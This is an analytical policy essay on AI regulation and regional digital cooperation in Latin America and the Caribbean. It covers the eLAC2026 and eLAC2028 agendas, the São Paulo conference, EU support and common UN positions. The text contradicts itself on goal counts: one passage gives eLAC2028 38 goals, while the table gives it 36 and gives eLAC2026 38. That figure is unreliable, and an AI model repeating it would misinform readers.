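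Countries can also apply existing rules to foreign companies. In July 2024 Brazil's data protection authority ordered Meta to stop training AI on Brazilians' posts or be fined R$50,000 a day. Meta suspended the practice, and the authority lifted the order in August after the company agreed to inform users better and make it easier for them to object. Brazil had leverage because it is a large market. A country such as Honduras has much less, and Meta might withdraw a product there.

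Waiting is also expensive, because a new right to an explanation costs more to honour once a welfare agency has spent five years building its work around a system that can't explain its decisions. If the agency requires explanations in the original contract, the supplier has to cover the cost or lose the sale.

Countries can heed ECLAC's warning and still adopt some rules early, because some rules need much less capacity than others. A ban on government social scoring needs little more than a court to enforce it. Publishing a list of the algorithms that public bodies use takes a few officials and a website. But testing the safety of a large AI model takes computing power and rare skills, so a small country would do better to rely on tests by foreign institutes or share the work with its neighbours.

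Governments should start with rules for their own use of AI, because these cover many of the most serious risks to rights and put no direct burden on start-ups. Peru's gradual deadlines are a sensible way to extend the rules to companies if the regulator uses the time to hire people. Brazil's plan allocates about R$103 million to regulation and governance, less than 0.5% of its budget. Doubling that amount would cost about a tenth as much as the planned supercomputer.

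## Regional cooperation and the eLAC2028 agenda

Jamaica or Honduras would struggle to run a good AI laboratory even with enough money, because a laboratory needs specialists in several subjects and a steady supply of students. ECLAC and CENIA see similar limits in computing, research, advanced talent and international standards, and recommend cooperation in all four, though some are much easier to share than others.

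### What countries can share

Public supercomputers are technically easy to share, but Brazil has 92% of the region's processing capacity, so sharing would replace some of its neighbours' dependence on American cloud companies with dependence on Brazil. Brazil would also need a reason to lend machines that its own scientists want to use. Its neighbours could pay for part of the next machine in return for a fixed share of its computing time.

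Countries could also store each other's backups. In slides for a regional forum in April 2026, CEPAL (2026), ECLAC under its Spanish initials, listed a study of "data embassies", which are servers abroad that stay under the control of the country that owns the data. Estonia has one in Luxembourg. A Caribbean island that kept a copy of its land and tax registers in Uruguay could restore them after a hurricane destroyed the originals.

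Research is easier to share because most of it can be done without a shared building. In the 1980s Argentina and Brazil set up a joint biotechnology centre that funds projects with teams in more than one country and runs short courses for young scientists. An AI centre could work the same way. Latam-GPT already has partners in 12 countries, though they mainly contribute text.

Advanced talent is the hardest of the four to share, since a researcher can work full time in only one place and neighbouring countries compete for the same people. But they can share training. Researchers from the region started Khipu, a week-long AI school, in Montevideo in 2019 and took it to Santiago in 2025. A student from Bolivia can meet leading specialists at Khipu without emigrating, but still needs a job at home afterwards.

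Taking part in international standards work requires the least money, because one engineer could attend the meetings and report to ten governments. If nobody from Latin America helps write a standard for testing speech recognition, the tests may leave out Andean Spanish or Brazilian Portuguese, and a product that fails to understand speakers in Cusco could still pass.

Voting together would also help. At the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a draft standard needs the support of two thirds of the participating countries that vote, and no more than a quarter of all votes may be against it. If 32 countries vote, nine can block a draft. The region has more than enough countries for that, if they join the committee and agree on what they want.

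The region already has a good example of joint purchasing, though it isn't among the four fields. Since 1979 the Pan American Health Organization has bought vaccines for governments through a revolving fund. Each country forecasts the doses it needs. The organization combines the orders and negotiates the price, and each country pays after delivery.

Governments could buy AI software in a similar way. If ten of them each wanted subscriptions for 5,000 officials at US$25 a month, the combined order would be worth US$15 million a year, and a 20% discount would save US$3 million. Software contracts vary more than vaccines do, so the governments would first have to agree on terms such as where the supplier stores the data and how a customer can end the contract.

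### How eLAC works

ECLAC's proposed framework for this cooperation, eLAC, predates most of the technology it now covers. Governments began a regional dialogue on the information society in 2000, according to ECLAC's catalogue. In 2005 they met in Rio de Janeiro to prepare for a UN summit on the subject and approved the first eLAC plan, a political commitment to reduce the digital divide.

They have renewed it ever since, and the priorities have changed with events. The seventh conference, held online in 2020 and chaired by Ecuador, dealt with the problems of the COVID-19 pandemic, according to ECLAC. The number of goals has varied widely, with 30 in the first plan and 83 in the second.

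For eLAC2026, the agenda before the current one, ECLAC describes four levels of coordination:

- **The ministerial conference** adopts the agenda. It now meets every two years.
- **The presiding officers** are a chair and several vice-chairs. Chile held the chair from 2024, and its six vice-chairs ranged in size from Trinidad and Tobago to Brazil.
- **The focal points** are the officials who handle eLAC matters for each government.
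- **The working groups** bring countries together on particular subjects.

The chair has recently gone to the country that hosts the conference. ECLAC is the technical secretariat, so it prepares documents, collects data and keeps the work going between conferences.

The goals aren't binding, and governments face no penalty for ignoring them. At the 2024 conference, the Uruguayan official Virginia Pardo called the agenda "fundamentally a space for dialogue and collaborative action" (MercoPress, 2024). The agendas have also had no fund of their own, so the money has to come from national budgets, development banks or foreign donors.

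Smaller groups of countries have gone further. Bolivia, Colombia, Ecuador and Peru belong to the Andean Community, whose decisions are binding on its members. One decision required phone companies to end extra charges for using a mobile phone in another member country from 2022. Members of a group like this could also agree to recognise each other's AI safety tests or degrees while other countries were still discussing the idea.

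A non-binding agenda still has some uses. Governments that disagree on most other issues can stay in it, and an official in Paraguay writing rules for government chatbots can find out who has already written them in Chile. A binding AI treaty among 33 countries would take years to negotiate, and much of it would be out of date by the time it took effect.

ECLAC also provides practical help through three programmes, described in its *eLAC* (2026). The Digital Transformation Laboratory designs and tests policies. It has produced guides to AI projects in government, a simulator that lets officials explore how digital technology might affect different industries, and methods for regulatory "sandboxes", in which companies test a product under a regulator's supervision before the normal rules fully apply. The Digital Transformation School trains public officials, with courses planned for Montevideo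 and Jamaica in 2026. The Digital Development Observatory publishes comparable data.

Courses and guides cost little and suit countries with few specialists. But they depend much more on the secretariat than on governments, so eLAC can look active even when ministries do nothing to advance its goals.

### What eLAC2026 achieved

More than 350 delegates approved eLAC2026 in Santiago in November 2024, according to Panamá América's *Aprueban Agenda Digital latinoamericana para 'desarrollar y aprovechar' la IA* (2024). The eLAC process was already 19 years old, but at the closing session, ECLAC reported, Chile's telecommunications undersecretary, Claudio Araya San Martín, said, "We want to start taking action".

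The eLAC2028 agenda has 38 goals. The text published by ECLAC has three axes: connectivity and infrastructure; governance and digital security; and innovation, emerging technologies and AI. It also has three thematic pillars, the first of which is using digital technology to develop production. ECLAC's 2026 note also lists digital well-being and the digitalisation of the state among the agenda's areas.

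For the São Paulo conference in December 2026, ECLAC prepared a review that covers the follow-up to eLAC2026 and the basis for eLAC2028. Combining the two makes sense because governments should know what worked before they choose new goals. However, ECLAC also supports the agenda and runs its programmes, so an outside reviewer would find it easier to report failures.

ILIA 2026 shows mixed results on the three axes. Fixed broadband has become cheaper but is still too expensive in most countries. Most AI strategies have no explicit budget. More countries have AI research centres, but few small companies use AI.

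Even the improvements are weak evidence that eLAC had an effect. More countries now teach AI in schools, for example, but ministries had a strong reason to act anyway once their pupils were using chatbots for homework. To credit the agenda, ECLAC would need evidence that a government did something it would not otherwise have done, such as copying a rule it first heard about in a working group.

The Observatory could help with this. According to CEPAL's slides, it has more than 83 indicators, 15 of them on AI, and covers all 33 countries, including the Caribbean states that ILIA omits. The total is about two indicators for each eLAC2026 goal. But figures such as the share of people online can improve without any effort from a country's government.

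The goals should be easier to check. "Strengthen high-performance computing" can describe almost anything. A better goal would be for every public supercomputer to offer a tenth of its hours to researchers from other member countries by December 2027, because anyone could then ask the computing centres whether they had done it. Ministers may prefer the vaguer wording because it is harder to check, so the secretariat's first draft is important.

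### The São Paulo conference

ECLAC and Brazil's science ministry organised the tenth ministerial conference, which met in São Paulo on 1 and 2 December 2026. Participants included governments, companies, civil society groups and technical specialists, according to Sociedad Noticias' *CEPAL reunirá a países de América Latina y el Caribe en Brasil* (2026). Rodríguez (2026) reported in *América Latina pacta su hoja de ruta hacia la soberanía digital* that on the second day 24 countries approved eLAC2028 and Brazil took over the chair. If all 24 belong to the region, nine of its 33 countries did not approve the agenda.

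| | eLAC2026 | eLAC2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted | Santiago, November 2024 | São Paulo, December 2026 |
| Chair | Chile | Brazil |
| Goals | 38 | 36 |
| Theme of ECLAC's main document | Using digital technology and AI to escape the development traps | Keeping more of the value that AI creates |

24 Horas calls eLAC2028 the region's "Digital and Artificial Intelligence Agenda", while its predecessor was called a digital agenda. Some of its 36 goals are meant to create the skills and conditions that AI infrastructure needs, and the others deal with the economic and social changes that AI brings.

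The conference's eight working sessions covered a wider range of subjects:

- digital sovereignty
- connectivity, computing and data
- digital government and public infrastructure
- AI for production
- talent, skills and changes in work
- inclusion, well-being and digital rights
- AI and democracy
- AI governance

Almost every ministry could find something it wants among the agenda's 36 goals, which helps to win broad support. But two years allows an average of only 20 days for each goal. A country with three officials in its digital office can't work on them all, and would do better to choose two or three that it needs anyway.

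Digital sovereignty has become more prominent since eLAC2026, which did not include it among its three axes. TeleSemana's *América Latina adopta la agenda eLAC2028 con la soberanía digital* (2026) presents it in the headline as the new agenda's regional priority. Governments with very different policies can accept the term. To Brazil it may mean a national supercomputer and control of public records. Argentina's government, which wants American companies to build data centres in Patagonia, could accept Llinás's version, in which a country buys from several suppliers and understands what it buys. These governments may therefore agree on the term but disagree when somebody proposes a joint project.

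Earlier in 2026, governments met in Santo Domingo and agreed on regional AI priorities for 2026 and 2027, building on declarations from Santiago in 2023 and Montevideo in 2024, according to UNESCO's *Latin America and the Caribbean Consolidate a Regional Roadmap* (2026). An expert quoted in SciDev.Net's *Latin America unites on ethical AI roadmap* (2026) criticised the absence of the word "sovereignty" from the agreement and called for better digital literacy.

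The Santo Domingo roadmap contains fairly practical measures. It provides for a free-to-join course in AI skills, a guide to handling disinformation incidents, and training on how to take gender into account in public policy. It also makes an existing working group on AI ethics permanent and commits ministers to meeting every year to assess progress.

The region therefore has two sets of AI priorities, working groups and ministerial meetings. UNESCO concentrates on ethics and ECLAC on production, but both cover skills and governance. Brazil can send different people to each set of meetings, while a small Caribbean state may have to send the same official to both, which takes that official away from doing the work at home. Holding the meetings in the same week, with a single progress report, would save time without requiring either UN body to give up its programme.

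### Support from Europe

The European Union is the most visible outside partner. It launched a Digital Alliance with Latin America and the Caribbean in Bogotá in March 2023, with an initial €145 million from the EU and its member states. The alliance covers policy talks, connections between research networks, satellite data and help for companies. Germany's development ministry and the agency GIZ also support ECLAC's Digital Transformation Laboratory.

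European funding has supported much of the work behind ECLAC's argument for ownership, including the 2025 edition of ILIA, Jung and Katz's economic study and the digital skills framework. ECLAC reported that the EU's ambassador, Claudia Gintersdorfer, called the 2025 index "a compass for the region" at its launch. This outside support is a little awkward for a region seeking more independence.

Donors also have their own interests. The EU wants allies in international negotiations, and it would like other countries to adopt rules similar to its own, which would make it easier for European companies to sell there. Officials who learn about AI regulation mainly from European advisers may see risk categories like those in Brazil's and Chile's bills as the normal solution, even where a simpler law would suit a small agency better.

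Accounts of the 2024 conference differ in emphasis. Panamá América reported that its main purpose was to approve the region's new agenda. *Latin American and Caribbean countries deepen regional cooperation on digital transformation* (2024), published by FIIAPP, a Spanish public agency that took part, describes the objective as promoting cooperation between the EU and the region. Both can be true, but only the agenda's approval would matter much to Latin American ministers without European grants.

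Still, European support creates less dependence than a cloud services contract. Few Latin American companies rely on a European AI model, and Europe itself buys most of its AI chips and much of its cloud computing from American companies. If the EU stopped funding ILIA, CENIA would have to find money elsewhere, whereas a hospital that lost its cloud service could lose access to its records.

Some of the projects directly reduce dependence. The BELLA link, for example, gave South American researchers a direct route to Europe for data that had usually travelled through the United States. The older route stayed in place, so researchers had two, which is close to what Llinás means by having several partners.

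The sums are also too small to give Europe much control. The alliance's initial €145 million is about €0.22 per person in the region and around 4% of the amount in Brazil's AI plan. Continuity is the more serious problem. The EU's current budget ends in 2027, a year before eLAC2028 does, so a programme that relies on European grants could stop halfway through the agenda. ECLAC and its member governments should decide now which programmes they would pay for themselves. The Observatory is a good candidate, because countries that can't measure their own progress have to rely on outside assessments.

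Having several partners can cause trouble when they are rivals. In February 2026 the United States revoked the visas of three Chilean officials in a dispute over a proposed undersea cable between Chile and China. A second cable would have given Chile more choice, but its government had to weigh that against angering the United States, with which it already had close ties. Neighbouring countries would be harder to punish if they acted together, though they would first have to agree on which partners they wanted.

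### Can the region speak with one voice?

Llinás wants the region to speak "with one voice", which is also ECLAC's official position. Its 2026 note calls for common positions in global debates on standards and governance. Salazar Onfray (2026), a former Chilean science minister, agrees in *La inteligencia artificial desde el Sur Global*, arguing that the region could contribute its experience of public health systems, social protection, data protection and cultural diversity, but that its voice will stay fragmented without stronger cooperation.

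The region's 33 countries could have considerable influence because they hold 17% of the votes in the UN General Assembly. They share problems, such as expensive computing and few local suppliers, that richer countries may overlook when they write rules for AI.

The UN's recent work on AI shows how hard it is to use those votes together. After negotiations led by Costa Rica and Spain, the General Assembly agreed without a vote in August 2025 to create an international scientific panel on AI and an annual dialogue on AI governance. In February 2026 the Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members by 117 votes to two, with the United States and Paraguay voting against.

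One Latin American country helped to create the panel, and six months later Paraguay voted against its membership. The disagreement was partly about whether the UN should have a role in AI at all, which technical preparation by ECLAC would not resolve. Paraguay is one of the closest allies in the region of the United States, which regarded the panel as an overreach.

The differences go back further. Weeks before the Santiago conference, Argentina dissociated itself from the Pact for the Future, a UN agreement of September 2024 that includes a Global Digital Compact. The text of eLAC2026 cites the pact, and Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, told the conference that the compact had opened a new field for global digital cooperation, MercoPress reported.

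Countries in the region also belong to different international groups. Brazil is a member of BRICS, a group of large emerging economies that includes China, Russia and India, while Argentina turned down an invitation to join in 2023. Chile, Colombia, Costa Rica and Mexico belong to the OECD. *BRICS avança em cooperação sobre inteligência artificial, conectividade e segurança digital* (Lobato, 2026) reports that BRICS communications ministers discussed AI and technological sovereignty in Pune, India, in August 2026. The meeting ended with a statement from the Indian chair, which the group uses when it lacks enough consensus for a joint declaration. Brazil may therefore have to defend one position with its neighbours and another with its BRICS partners, who don't always agree among themselves.

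It isn't clear who would speak for the region either. The African Union has a permanent commission and a seat in the G20, the group of major economies, while Latin America has three G20 members, Argentina, Brazil and Mexico. ECLAC can't take on the role because its members include the United States, Canada and several European countries. CELAC, the political forum of all 33 countries in the region, has no permanent secretariat. Brazil could speak as chair of eLAC, but only on points the other members had approved.

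Countries agree more easily on subjects that don't require them to choose between the United States and China. Argentina, Brazil, Chile, Colombia, Costa Rica, Mexico and Peru adopted the OECD's AI principles in 2019, when their governments ranged from left to right. Those principles are so general, however, that a government can support "trustworthy AI" without changing any policy.

The region should look for requests that are more specific than that but no more divisive. For example, it could ask AI companies to publish how well their models work in Spanish, Portuguese and the larger indigenous languages, or ask for cheaper access to computing for universities in poorer countries. Neither request would require Paraguay to oppose the United States or Brazil to leave BRICS. The UN holds its next dialogue on AI governance in New York in 2027, while Brazil is still chair. A short list of requests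 signed by all 24 countries that approved eLAC2028 would have more influence there than separate speeches from each of them.
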